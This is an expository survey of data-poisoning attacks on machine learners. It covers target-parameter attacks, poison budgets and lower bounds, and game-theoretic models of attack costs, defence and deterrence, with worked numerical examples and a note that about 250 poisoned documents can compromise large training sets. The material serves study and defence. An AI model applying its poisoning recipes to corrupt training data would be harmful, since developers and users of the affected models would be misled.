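Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, tested goals of this kind, which they describe as "fictitious but illustrative". In one experiment they altered data on 1,600 wines so that alcohol alone seemed to determine quality. In another they altered 4,601 emails so that a spam filter would ignore the word "credit". With such a goal, w† fixes the model's answer to every input, so an attacker who wants the model to stay accurate on other inputs must build that accuracy into the target.

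In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) use target parameters as a general method. Whatever the goal, the attacker first finds a model that achieves it, then looks for data that will lead training to that model. Their algorithm trains on the current data, finds the example on which the current model's loss exceeds the target model's loss by the most, adds it to the data and repeats. For convex losses with suitable regularisation (a penalty on large parameters), they prove that the trained model gets as close to the target as the attacker likes, provided training on some data set could produce that target.

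In one test, the target model classified everyone in a subgroup of low earners as high earners. The algorithm added 1,866 poisoned records to 15,682 real ones, and accuracy on the subgroup fell from 100% to 0.5%. The researchers chose the target model with a rule of thumb and did not settle how to find the best one. The choice matters because two models may both approve the same loan, but one may take many more poisoned records to produce.

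### Budgets, limits and penalties

An attacker without limits could replace the entire training set, so the formulas restrict what the attacker can do. Mei and Zhu allow for a fixed poisoning budget, as do Ma and colleagues. The formulas may also limit how far the attacker can move each example. Xu and colleagues, for instance, allow only image changes that people can't see and require the labels to stay the same.

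A penalty adds the attacker's effort to the cost:

$$\min_{D}\; C(w^{*}) + \lambda\, E(D, D_0)$$

Here D₀ is the original training set, D is the altered one, E measures the size of the alterations and λ sets the weight given to that size. Under a budget, changes carry no penalty until the limit is reached, so the attacker uses the whole budget if doing so helps at all. Under a penalty, the attacker stops when the penalty for a further change would exceed its benefit, which may be before making any change. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) applies the same idea to data that arrive one item at a time, adding up both terms at every step.

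The way the attacker measures effort can change the attack completely. Mei and Zhu describe an attacker who wants to hide a warming trend in records of how many days a Wisconsin lake was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the 101 records slopes down by about 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wants a slope of at least zero. If effort is the sum of the squared changes, the attack that takes the least effort changes the records by amounts that rise evenly from −5 days in 1900 to +5 days in 2000, altering them by a total of 255 days. If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the attack that takes the least effort alters a single record at one end, for example by adding about 172 days to 2000. The total is smaller, but anyone who looked at the data would notice the change.

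Stealthier attacks are usually less effective. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) attacked logistic regression on MNIST digits with 3% poison. Accuracy fell by about 23 percentage points when pixel values were unrestricted, and by 11 when the poisoned images had to stay within the range of the clean ones. A defence that removes outliers recovered 10 points against the unrestricted attack but only 1.6 against the restricted one. The unrestricted attack still reduced accuracy more after filtering, by 12.8 points compared with 9.7, so an attacker who wanted only damage would have gained nothing by hiding from that filter.

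### Twelve points on a line

A small example shows how the goal changes the attack. Inputs are points on a line from two classes, "lower" and "upper", which are normally distributed with means of 0 and 10 and a standard deviation of 2. The training set has 100 points from each class, and for simplicity their averages are exactly 0 and 10. The classifier puts its boundary halfway between the two averages, at 5. It misclassifies an input that is more than 2.5 standard deviations from its own class mean in the direction of the other class, which happens about 0.62% of the time.

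An attacker wants the classifier to assign the input 5.5 to the lower class. The boundary has to move past 5.5, so the lower average has to rise above 1. Twelve points at 10, falsely labelled "lower", raise it to 120/112 ≈ 1.07 and move the boundary to about 5.54. The error rate falls to 0.28% for the lower class and rises to 1.28% for the upper class, averaging 0.78%. In a test on 1,000 inputs, the developer would expect about eight errors instead of six, a difference that could easily be chance.

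More generally, k planted points at position z raise the lower average to kz/(100 + k), so the attacker needs k > 100/(z − 1).

| Position of points labelled "lower" | Points needed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 6 |
| 10 | 12 |
| 6 | 21 |
| 1 or below | No number is enough |

A point at 10 is five standard deviations from the centre of the lower class, so a filter that discards everything beyond three would remove it. Points at 6 would get through, but the attacker would need nine more of them. The attacker could also avoid false labels by adding twelve points at 20, correctly labelled "upper", which would raise the upper average to 11.07 and move the boundary to the same 5.54.

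A second attacker also has twelve points, can place them anywhere from −10 to 20, and wants to cause as many errors as possible. The best choice is to put all twelve at 20 with the label "lower" (or, equally good, at −10 with the label "upper"). The lower average rises to 2.14, the boundary moves to 6.07 and the error rate more than doubles, to 1.30%. The input 5.5 is again in the lower class, so the first attacker is indifferent between boundaries of 5.54 and 6.07. The developer prefers 5.54, so the two are not pure opponents. The worst-case ceiling of 1.30% on the error rate holds against both attackers, but it doesn't stop either from moving 5.5 into the lower class.

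### Targets that are out of reach

If the attacker can plant points only at 1 or below with the label "lower", no budget is large enough. Lu and colleagues ask what limits remain when the attacker can plant any inputs at all. Training generally stops where the gradient of the average loss is zero, the gradient being a list of how much the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. At the attacker's target w†, the clean data usually have a gradient g_c that is not zero, so training on them alone would move away from w†. The poison has to cancel that gradient with its own average gradient g_p:

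$$g_c(w^{\dagger}) + \varepsilon\, g_p(w^{\dagger}) = 0$$

As before, ε is the number of poisoned examples per clean one. If no possible g_p satisfies the equation, the attacker cannot reach w† at that value of ε.

For logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, the contribution of each planted example has a limit. Suppose there are two classes, and let t be the score that the target model gives to the example's label, positive if the model agrees with the label and negative if it does not. Taking the inner product of the example's gradient with w† gives −t/(1 + eᵗ), which is never lower than about −0.28. It reaches that value at t ≈ 1.28. At higher scores the target model already fits the example so well that training on it has little effect. Cancelling the clean gradient therefore requires

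$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \tau = \max\left\{ \frac{\langle w^{\dagger},\, g_c(w^{\dagger}) \rangle}{0.28},\; 0 \right\}.$$

If the inner product in the numerator is 0.14, for example, the attacker needs at least one poisoned record for every two clean ones, however carefully the attacker designs them. Linear regression with squared error has no such minimum because a label can be as extreme as the attacker likes, so a single record could set the prediction to any number in the ten-record example.

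With more than two classes, the bound is still necessary but may not be sufficient, and the divisor is larger, about 1.1 for ten classes. The same holds for neural networks. Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce a target model that reduced the accuracy of logistic regression on MNIST by 71 points. The two-class formula gives τ = 1.15, which means more poison than clean data, and the proven ten-class bound is about a quarter of that. Yet with only 10% poison, less than either figure, their attack reduced accuracy by 64 points.

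Putting the exact target out of reach did little to protect the developer in that experiment, because the attacker wanted errors and many other parameters would produce them. The minimum budget for a goal is the smallest budget needed to reach any model that achieves it, and checking every such model may be infeasible. Xu and colleagues apply the bound to single inputs by shifting a clean model's parameters just far enough to give the wanted label, then calculating τ for the shifted model. This helps estimate how hard an input is to attack, but it doesn't prove a minimum, since another model might give the same label and need less poison.

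Suya and colleagues derive a different lower bound by comparing the target with alternatives. Leaving out regularisation, the number of planted points must satisfy, for every other model w that some point could favour less than w†,

$$|D_p| \;\ge\; \frac{L(w^{\dagger};\, D_c) - L(w;\, D_c)}{\max_{x,y}\,\big[\ell(w;\, x, y) - \ell(w^{\dagger};\, x, y)\big]}.$$

The numerator is how much better w fits the clean data than w† does, measured by total loss. The denominator is the most that a single planted point can narrow that gap. With fewer points than this ratio, w would still fit the combined data better, so training would not choose w†. For the attack on low earners, the bound was 1,667 points, close to the 1,866 that the algorithm used. For a target with a 5% error rate on handwritten ones and sevens, the bound was 874 points but the algorithm used 1,737, so either the bound is loose there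 or a more efficient attack exists.

These bounds depend on the target model. Ma and colleagues prove a bound that covers every goal with a non-negative cost, if the developer trains with differential privacy. Differential privacy adds random noise so that changing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ρ, and a smaller ρ gives stronger privacy. The attacker must then change at least (ln r)/ρ records to divide the expected cost C by r. With ρ = 0.1, a tenfold reduction takes at least 24 records, whether the attacker wants a loan, a backdoor or a particular set of parameters. The protection weakens exponentially as the attacker changes more records, and the noise generally makes the model less accurate for everyone.

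### Why the attacker wants the goal

None of these formulas includes the attacker's reason for attacking or the value of success. Suppose the twelve points in the example are false records that cost $100 each, and having 5.5 in the lower class is worth $5,000 to the attacker. The attack costs $1,200, so it is worthwhile. At $500 per record it would cost $6,000, and a sensible attacker would not attempt it. A formula with a budget of twelve points gives the same attack in both cases.

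The weight λ in the penalty version could represent this trade-off, but researchers usually just pick a number. Mei and Zhu set it to 0.1 for the wine data and 0.01 for the spam data, and neither value is based on what an attacker would earn. The cost C is often a training loss, which is convenient to optimise but has no fixed relation to money or any other benefit. Two attackers with the same C may therefore respond very differently to a fine, a higher price for false records or an offer of the loan on other terms.

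The effort term has a similar problem when it stands for the risk of detection, because E(D, D₀) depends only on the data and can't reflect what the developer checks. In these problems, the developer only trains the model, and the attacker usually knows the training algorithm in advance.

The same objective can also describe attackers who have different reasons for keeping collateral damage low. A loan applicant may want the lender's other decisions to stay accurate only so that nobody investigates, whereas a hospital that slips favourable records into the training data of a shared diagnostic model may need accurate diagnoses for its own patients. If the developer stopped testing accuracy, the applicant would no longer have a reason to protect it, but the hospital still would.

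## Attack costs, the order of moves and deterrence

An attacker who knows how to reach a goal still has to decide whether it is worth the cost. If twelve false records cost $1,200 and success is worth $5,000, an attack pays on average only if it has more than a 24% chance of working. The developer could therefore deter the attacker with a defence that lowers that chance to 20%, even though an attack could still succeed. However, this works only if the attacker expects the defence to be running, and once the attacks stop, the developer has a reason to save money by switching the defence off.

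### Attack or not, defend or not

*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a network of cars that broadcast their position and speed. The cars train a detector of falsified messages by federated learning, in which participants train on their own data and share only the resulting parameters. An attacker who controls some of the cars changes a tenth of their genuine training messages to resemble extreme falsified ones, but keeps the label "genuine". The detector then accepts falsified messages that have the same features. The defence looks for training messages whose features do not fit their labels, and relabels or removes them. Neither the attack nor the defence changes the detector's ordinary accuracy much, so the game leaves accuracy out.

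The attacker decides whether to attack and the defender decides whether to defend, without seeing each other's choice. An attack succeeds with probability r_A if the defender does not defend, and with a lower probability r_D if the defender does. Attacking costs c_A and defending costs c_D, both as fractions of the value of an attack that is sure to succeed. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains from a success. Each cell lists the defender's payoff first.

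| | Attacker stays out | Attacker attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender does nothing** | 0, 0 | −r_A, r_A − c_A |
| **Defender defends** | −c_D, 0 | −r_D − c_D, r_D − c_A |

The equilibrium depends on how the costs compare with the two success rates and with Δ = r_A − r_D, the reduction the defence achieves.

| Costs | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| c_A above r_A | No attack and no defence |
| c_A below r_A, c_D above Δ | Attack, no defence |
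| c_A below r_D, c_D below Δ | Attack in spite of the defence |
| c_A between r_D and r_A, c_D below Δ | Both players randomise |

The players randomise when the attack pays only against an undefended system and the defence costs less than the damage it prevents. If the attacker attacks with probability p_A, defending saves p_AΔ on average, so the defender is indifferent when this equals c_D. If the defender defends with probability p_D, an attack succeeds with probability r_A − p_DΔ, so the attacker is indifferent when this equals c_A. Hence

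$$p_A = \frac{c_D}{\Delta}, \qquad p_D = \frac{r_A - c_A}{\Delta}.$$

If, for example, r_A = 0.8, r_D = 0.2, c_A = 0.5 and c_D = 0.1, the attacker gains 0.3 by attacking an undefended system and loses 0.3 by attacking a defended one. At equilibrium, the attacker attacks one time in six and the defender defends half the time. The attacker's average payoff is zero and the defender's is −p_A r_A, or about −0.133.

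### Why higher attack costs may not reduce attacks

The formula for p_A does not contain the attacker's cost, c_A, so the attacker still attacks one time in six if c_A rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The defender responds to the higher cost by defending one time in six instead of half the time, and still averages −0.133. The attacks stop altogether only when c_A reaches 0.8. Lowering the defender's cost, c_D, has a more direct effect, since halving it halves the rate of attack.

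The same thing happens in the inspection game, a standard model of law enforcement. Criminals gain g from an undetected crime and lose p if an inspector catches them, while inspectors lose k by inspecting and gain r for a catch. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) explain in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* that the equilibrium crime rate is k/r, so neither a bigger penalty nor a smaller gain reduces crime. Each player's probability has to make the other player indifferent, so it depends only on the other player's payoffs.

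No defence in the car game can produce an equilibrium without attacks unless c_A is at least r_A. If the attacker never attacked, the defender would save c_D by doing nothing, and the attacker would then gain by attacking. The condition concerns an undefended system, so a better defence cannot help to meet it.

This limits what Sagduyu and colleagues can claim for their defence. They conclude that a larger Δ "shifts the system toward no-attack dominance, enabling attack-deterring equilibria". In the example, the attacker attacks one time in six with the defence instead of every time, and a more effective defence would reduce this further. But the defence does not widen the range of costs at which the attacker never attacks. In their results, the ranges in which attacks occur grow as the attacker controls more cars, because the attack then succeeds more often.

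An earlier game, in *Securing NextG Systems against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning* (Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi, 2023), had a related result. The only defence was to control the admission of participants, and each one admitted added a cost. As costs rose, fewer participants joined, the attacker attacked more often and its payoff did not fall.

### The gain from committing first

Now suppose the defender can visibly commit to defending just over half the time. An attack would succeed slightly less than half the time and cost 0.5, so the attacker stays out. The defender pays 0.1 in about half of all cases and gets about −0.05, compared with −0.133 before. In general,

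$$\underbrace{-\frac{c_D\,(r_A - c_A)}{\Delta}}_{\text{with commitment}} \;-\; \underbrace{\left(-\frac{c_D\, r_A}{\Delta}\right)}_{\text{without}} \;=\; \frac{c_A\, c_D}{\Delta}.$$

In the example the gain is 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.083. Since c_D/Δ is the rate of attack without commitment, the gain equals the effort the attacker would have spent on attacking. A successful attack only moves value from one side to the other, so the two sides together lose exactly what they spend. The attacker gets zero with or without commitment, so the whole saving goes to the defender. The zero-sum version of the game has the same equilibria but would not show this saving.

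*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) proves the result for all two-by-two games with this pattern of preferences. The leader commits to the same probability as at the equilibrium, the follower complies, and the follower's payoff does not change. The follower is indifferent at exactly that probability, but any increase makes complying strictly better. The proof also covers an inspector with a limited number of inspections. The other side then complies while any inspections remain and violates the rules once they run out. A developer with a fixed audit budget would face the same risk.

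Commitment therefore barely changes what the defender does but completely changes how the attacker responds. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) reports a similar pattern in security games, where a defender with limited resources protects a set of targets. Under a minor assumption, every policy that is best for the defender to commit to is also an equilibrium policy when both sides move at once.

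Commitment can also make an expensive defence useful. If c_D were 0.7, defending against an attack that was sure to come would cost more than the 0.6 it saved. Without commitment, the defender would never defend, the attacker would always attack and the defender would get −0.8. Committing to defend just over half the time would stop the attacks at a cost of about 0.35. With commitment, higher attack costs also help the defender, because they reduce the amount of defence needed. If c_A is 0.7 and c_D is the original 0.1, the defender needs to defend only about one time in six and gets roughly −0.017. No commitment can deter an attacker whose cost is below r_D, because the attacker gains even when the defender always defends.

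### Filters without a fixed equilibrium

The attacker in the car game can avoid the cost by not attacking. Ou and Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, leave out that cost and ask how strictly a developer should filter data. The attacker chooses how far from the centre of the data to place poison, which does more damage further out. The defender discards every point beyond some radius, including honest ones. The game is zero-sum, so the attacker also gains when the defender discards honest data, an assumption that fits someone who wants to damage the model better than someone who wants a loan.

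No single radius is likely to be stable. The attacker's best response to a filter is to plant poison just inside its edge. The defender then tightens the filter a little, and the attacker moves inwards. Eventually, further tightening would do more harm by removing honest data than good by removing poison. The defender would then do better to drop the filter, and the attacker would move back out. The exception is when tightening the filter stops being worthwhile at exactly the distance where poison stops being useful to the attacker. Ou and Samavi consider this very rare. Ou (2020), in the thesis *Game Theoretic Analysis of Defence Algorithms Against Data Poisoning Attack*, points out that the attacker would then have no incentive to attack.

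Ou and Samavi therefore let the defender randomise. They tested this on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails, with the attacker controlling 20% of the training data. A defender who removed either 5.8% or 15.7% of the points, with nearly equal probability, got 85.6% accuracy. Choosing among three radii gave 86.1%, and more radii added almost nothing. Both results beat every fixed filter they tried.

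Later tests in Ou's thesis were less favourable to randomising. For a filter that removes points on which a clean model has a high loss, the method chose a fixed threshold rather than a randomised one on both datasets. This removed 9% of the honest points in Spambase and 0.6% in a set of handwritten ones and sevens. The method also needs a penalty for discarding honest data. The thesis set it at 0.2 percentage points of accuracy for each 1% removed, and a different value could produce a different policy.

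Ou explains why the two sides move simultaneously in this model even though poisoning comes before filtering. The defender cannot work out the attacker's choice from data that may be contaminated, and the attacker cannot foresee which radius the defender will choose. Publishing the odds of each radius would make the defender a leader, but the defender would gain nothing from this in a zero-sum game.

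### Repeated data collection

A developer who collects data again and again can respond to earlier attacks. Fu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks*, model a collector who discards extreme values in every round and an attacker who sees where the previous cut-off was. Each side can play soft or hard. The numbers below are illustrative but follow the ordering that the paper assumes, with the collector's payoff first. (The paper's own table has the signs of one cell's attack payoffs reversed.)

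| | Mild poison | Extreme poison |
|---|---|---|
| **Light trimming** | −3, 2 | −11, 10 |
| **Heavy trimming** | −6, 0 | −6, 0 |

In a single round the collector trims heavily, because the attacker would exploit light trimming with extreme poison, though both sides would prefer light trimming and mild poison. Fu and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. The comparison is loose, since this collector would trim lightly if it could rely on the attacker to use only mild poison.

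Repetition gives the attacker a reason for restraint. In the strategy that Fu and colleagues call tit-for-tat, the collector trims lightly until the data quality falls below a set level, then trims heavily for good. Suppose an attacker gains g per round from extreme poison and g − δ from mild poison. Extreme poison goes unnoticed with probability p in each round, detection ends all future gains, and each round is worth d times as much as the one before. Restraint is then worth (g − δ)/(1 − d) in total and extreme poison g/(1 − dp), so the attacker holds back if

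$$\delta < \frac{d\,(1-p)}{1-dp}\; g.$$

With d = 0.9 and detection half the time, the attacker would give up as much as 82% of the gain to keep the arrangement. With detection one time in ten, the figure falls to 47%. The arrangement also fails if the final round is known, because the attacker would use extreme poison in that round and the collector, expecting this, would have no reason to be lenient in the round before.

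The threat deters only extreme poison, so the collector must tolerate mild poison. Random variation in honest data can also trigger the punishment by mistake. A second strategy, the elastic strategy, therefore adjusts the cut-off in proportion to the attacker's last move and lets the cut-off recover.

The measured benefits are small. On a dataset of 600 records with a poison ratio of 0.4, a classifier's accuracy was 96.8% without an attack and 95.5% with an attack and no defence. Fixed trimming lowered accuracy slightly further, to 95.1% and 94.9%. Tit-for-tat reached 96.1%, and two elastic versions reached 95.6% and 95.7%. The scripted attacks differed between defences, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy. When there was very little poison, accepting all the data worked best.

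### How much deterrence to buy

Attackers can often choose how hard to try. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) describe a race to find a flaw in an AI system. Their examples involve malicious prompts more than poisoned data, but the trade-off is similar. The defender leads by paying for a rate m of finding flaws and a rate μ of repairing the system after a break-in. The attacker sees these and pays for a rate of its own, at a cost of b per unit. If the attacker wins the race, each unit of time until the repair is worth v. In simplified notation, the attacker gives up when mμ reaches θ = v/b, and below that level

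$$P(\text{break-in}) = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{m\mu}{\theta}}.$$

Attack costs matter here because the defender has committed, and doubling b halves the level of defence needed for deterrence. Because of the square root, getting a quarter of the way to θ already cuts the chance of a break-in to a half, but removing the rest requires going all the way to θ. An attacker may also respond to better flaw-finding by working harder at first. With μ fixed, the attacker's effort rises until mμ reaches a quarter of θ and then declines, although the chance of a break-in falls throughout.

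Full deterrence may therefore cost more than it is worth. With the repair rate fixed, Majumdar and Chavan show that the defender should choose it only if an extra unit of m costs no more than Lb/(2v), where L is the defender's loss per unit of time. If L equals v, full deterrence is worthwhile only if finding flaws costs the defender at most half as much as it costs the attacker. A defender with higher costs should buy less protection, perhaps none, and accept some attacks.

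### What the attacker can see

A commitment deters only people who know about it and believe it. According to *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016), the usual argument for assuming that they do is that a defender can build a reputation for a particular random policy. A mail provider that retrains its filter every week might manage this, but a company that trains a large model once a year would find it harder. Outsiders can also rarely tell whether the company skipped a check.

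For randomising to help, the attacker must also know the odds but not the current draw. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) shows that if an attacker sees the draw before acting, randomising is no better than the best fixed defence. In the car example, an attacker who could tell when the defence was off would attack exactly then. Defending half the time would then give the defender −0.45, compared with −0.1 for defending all the time.

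Imperfect observation is less of a problem for random policies than for fixed ones. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) recounts a debate that began in 1995, when Bagwell questioned whether committing to a fixed action is worth anything if followers observe it with errors. Later authors found that a leader who commits to a random policy keeps the advantage of committing. But if checking the policy costs money, an attacker who already expects the announced policy has no reason to check it, and a defender whom nobody checks has a reason to do less than the policy requires.

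### What attacks cost

To set the right rate of defence, the defender has to know the attacker's cost, c_A. If the true value in the car example were 0.4 instead of 0.5, a defender who defended half the time would be attacked every time and get −0.55. Defending more than necessary does much less harm, since each extra ten percentage points costs the defender 0.01. A defender who is unsure of c_A should therefore choose a higher rate. Defending every time costs 0.1 and deters any attacker whose cost is above 0.2.

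Sagduyu and colleagues do not estimate either cost from real attacks. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) gives one of the few measurements, about 76 hours of GPU time to choose an effective set of poisoned examples for a small benchmark. At $2 an hour, that would come to about $150, which an attacker using cruder poison would not need to spend.

*TARE* (2026) confirmed the finding of Souly and colleagues that about 250 poisoned documents can be enough for an attack to succeed, however large the training set, and success stayed flat up to 5,000 documents. A filter that caught nine in ten poisoned documents would raise the number an attacker has to submit from 250 to 2,500, but the developer would have to run it on all the data. Going back to a clean version of the model would mean restarting training almost from scratch, because if 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly, the first appears on average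 0.4% of the way through.

People don't always carry out an attack just because it is cheap. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) showed that anyone could control a modest part of popular image datasets by buying expired web domains that the datasets still listed. The researchers checked whether anyone was already exploiting this and reported that nobody was. Potential attackers may have had no use for the attack or not known about it.

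Some security researchers propose raising the attacker's costs directly. *Security Without Detection* (2025) estimates that such a defence for small connected devices would cost an attacker between $1.10 and $312, and the defender about half a cent. Even under unfavourable assumptions, the attacker's cost stays more than 100 times the defender's, which the paper treats as enough to deter attackers whose target is worth less than $10,000. But attackers compare their costs with their own expected gains, not with the defender's costs. A cost of $312 would not deter somebody with a one in ten chance of gaining $10,000. The paper also excludes attacks that need only one attempt, and a poisoner may need to submit data only once.

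### Attackers who do not calculate

*Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) distinguishes opportunistic attackers, whom a modest extra cost can discourage, from those on a mission, who value success so highly that no realistic cost will stop them. The defender can only hope to delay the second group or learn about it.

Other attackers may care about costs without working out a best response. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an observation by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradient-based optimisation to evade detection. This observation concerns evasion rather than poisoning, and it bears more on attackers' methods than on their motives, since someone who never computes a gradient can still see that an attack isn't worth the trouble.

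In Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations, criminals and inspectors copy others who have earned more instead of calculating their best move. In very large populations, the rates of crime and inspection circle around the equilibrium indefinitely. In small ones, chance eventually eliminates one of the strategies, and a high penalty makes crime more likely to be the one that disappears. Penalties only slightly larger than the gain from crime also work well, and those in between work worst. When inspectors are extremely scarce, the size of the penalty stops mattering. These results depend on pure copying, which means nobody in the model can reinvent a crime that has died out, although a real attacker could.

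The defender in the car example can allow for some attackers who ignore costs. Defending just over half the time gives the defender −0.05 if the attacker is deterred and −0.55 if not. Defending every time gives −0.1 and −0.3 in the same two cases. The defender should therefore defend every time if more than one in six potential attackers would attack regardless.

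## Attackers who need their contribution to be accepted

When a developer rejects a poisoned contribution, neither side gets anything from it. The poison can't influence a model that never trains on it, and an attacker who hoped for payment goes unpaid. Attackers therefore want their contributions to pass the developer's checks. A developer who needs data also wants contributions to pass, but the two sides disagree about how accurate the accepted data should be.

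*Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2024) models this shared interest. The name comes from coding theory, which studies how to recover data from redundant copies when some are wrong. The paper's main application is machine learning on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. Programs on a blockchain, called smart contracts, have too little computing power to train a model, so they pay outsiders to do the calculations. Others need facts from outside the blockchain, such as market prices, and pay people to report them. In both cases, the program can request the same number from several participants and compare the answers, but it can't identify which participants are honest.

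### One honest report and one false one

Suppose a collector wants to know a number u and asks two participants, one honest and one an attacker. The honest participant reports u plus an error somewhere between −Δ and Δ, for example from rounding. The attacker knows u and can add any error at all. The collector accepts the two reports, y₁ and y₂, if they are close enough:

$$|y_1 - y_2| \le \eta\,\Delta$$

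It then estimates u as the midpoint, (y₁ + y₂)/2. Two honest reports never differ by more than 2Δ, so η = 2 is the strictest rule that always accepts them.

Let p be the probability of acceptance and s the mean squared error of the accepted estimates. The collector's payoff rises with p and falls with s, while the attacker's payoff rises with both. The smart contract makes η public, so the attacker sees it before choosing an error. This is therefore a Stackelberg game with the collector as leader.

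The attacker doesn't see the honest report, so a large error risks rejection. Suppose the true price is 100, Δ is 1 and η is 6.75. The collector always accepts a report of 105.75 from the attacker and always rejects one of 110. It accepts a report of 106.14 whenever the honest report is at least 99.39, which happens about 81% of the time if honest errors are spread evenly. When it accepts 106.14, the estimate is between 102.8 and 103.6.

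### The curve of worst errors

The attacker can choose any probability distribution for its error, and its payoff could take many forms. To simplify the problem, Akbari Nodehi and colleagues first find the largest mean squared error the attacker can cause at a given threshold while keeping the probability of acceptance at p or higher. This maximum doesn't depend on the attacker's payoff, and plotting it against p gives a curve, c_η(p). An attacker that wants both error and acceptance would never cause less error than it could at the same p, so its best response must lie on this curve.

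The rest is a search over two numbers. For each η, the collector finds the point on the curve that the attacker likes best. If the attacker is indifferent between several points, the collector assumes the one that is worst for the collector. It then picks the η whose point gives it the highest payoff.

To trace the curve, consider an attacker who reports u + z or u − z with equal probability. A larger z means more error and less acceptance. For some values of p, the attacker can do better by mixing two sizes of z, and the paper proves that nothing more complicated helps. If honest errors are spread evenly and Δ = 1, the general formula reduces to

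$$c_\eta(p) = \frac{(\eta+2)^2}{4} - \frac{3(\eta+2)\,p}{2} + \frac{7p^2}{3}.$$

This holds for every p when η is above about 2.7, and for p up to about 0.79 when η = 2. Where it doesn't hold, mixing two sizes of z gives a slightly larger error.

A later tutorial, *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026), works through an example in which the attacker's payoff is log s + ¾ log p and the collector's is 25p − s. On each curve, this attacker's best point is

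$$p \approx 0.092\,(\eta+2), \qquad s \approx 0.132\,(\eta+2)^2.$$

As the threshold loosens, acceptance therefore rises in proportion to η + 2, but squared error rises with (η + 2)². The collector gains from loosening the threshold up to about 6.75 and loses beyond that. The table compares that threshold with the strict rule, using natural logarithms for the attacker's payoff.

| Threshold η | Acceptance p | Squared error s | Collector's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
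|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 2.10 | 7.15 | 0.0 |
| 6.75 | 0.807 | 10.07 | 10.1 | 2.15 |

Both players are better off under the looser rule, which cannot happen between pure opponents. The strict rule is more accurate, but under it the collector has to throw away almost two thirds of the reports.

### Recovering data without an honest majority

Methods such as taking the median of all reports work only if honest participants outnumber dishonest ones. With one of each, the collector can see that the reports disagree but can't tell which is right. A pure opponent would always make the reports disagree, so the collector would never get an estimate. In the example, the collector gets an estimate about four times in five because the attacker wants it to.

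On an open network, one person can also pose as many participants, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. In a second *Game of Coding* paper, Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2024) studied one honest participant among any number of attackers. The collector accepts if the highest and lowest reports are within ηΔ of each other, and takes their midpoint. They prove that adding attackers changes neither the best threshold nor either side's payoff.

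In the price example, if the honest report is 100 and the attacker reports 106, the midpoint is 103. Nine identities reporting 106 still give 103. If one of them reports 99.5 instead, the midpoint falls to 102.75, which is closer to the truth. The attacker therefore does best when all its identities report the same extreme value. An average would be 103 with one false report but 105.4 with nine. A median with no acceptance rule would be worse still, because a majority of attackers could move it as far as they liked.

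This resistance to extra identities depends on the attacker wanting acceptance. One vandal among a hundred honest participants could submit an absurd number every time, and the collector would have to reject everything, even though the median would have been fine. The tutorial acknowledges that the method fails against attackers who don't care whether their contributions are accepted.

More honest participants don't always help the collector. The collector doesn't know how many there are, so it sets η as if there were only one. An attacker who knows the real number can adjust its errors to it, and in one of the paper's examples this left the collector worse off than it would have been with fewer honest participants.

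### How much error is acceptable

A squared error of 10.07 means the estimate is typically off by about 3.2Δ. The honest report is never off by more than Δ, and on its own it would have a mean squared error of 0.33. Whether 3.2Δ is good enough depends on the use. A $3 error in a $100 price might not matter to someone valuing a large portfolio, but it would matter a lot to a trader.

The collector accepts this much error because acceptance has a weight of 25 in its payoff. If the weight were below about 11, the strict threshold would be best. Neither number comes from a real system, so the example shows that loosening the threshold can increase the collector's payoff, but not how often it would.

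The payoff also subtracts the full squared error, even if the collector rarely accepts an estimate. It may be more natural to count errors only when the collector accepts an estimate, with a payoff of p(25 − s). The best threshold would then be about 6, so the case for loosening would still hold.

Another of the tutorial's examples depends more on whether the attacker gains from errors that the collector never uses. The attacker's payoff is log s + ¼ log(p + 0.3), where s is the error of accepted estimates, and the collector's is p − s. At equilibrium the collector accepts nothing, which the tutorial explains by saying that the two sides' interests are too far apart for cooperation. But the attacker's payoff includes s even when no estimates are accepted. An attacker who gained only from errors that the collector used would have a reason to avoid having every estimate rejected.

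### When the collector doesn't know the attacker's payoff

To find the threshold of 6.75, the collector had to know that the attacker's weight on acceptance was ¾. If the weight were really ¼, the attacker would respond to η = 6.75 with errors that the collector accepted only 33% of the time, and the mean squared error would be 15.1. The collector's payoff would be about −7 instead of the 10.1 it expected, which is worse than the 0.6 it would have received under the strict rule.

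*Game of Coding With an Unknown Adversary* (Akbarinodehi, Moradi and Maddah-Ali, 2025) proposes that the collector learn by experiment. It tries each of a range of thresholds many times and records how often it accepts. It can't observe the error, because it never learns the true value of u, but it can infer the error from the acceptance rate, because every best response lies on the curve. At η = 2, for example, an acceptance rate of 0.37 implies a squared error of about 2.1, whatever the attacker's payoff. The collector can then calculate its own payoff at each threshold and keep the threshold with the highest payoff.

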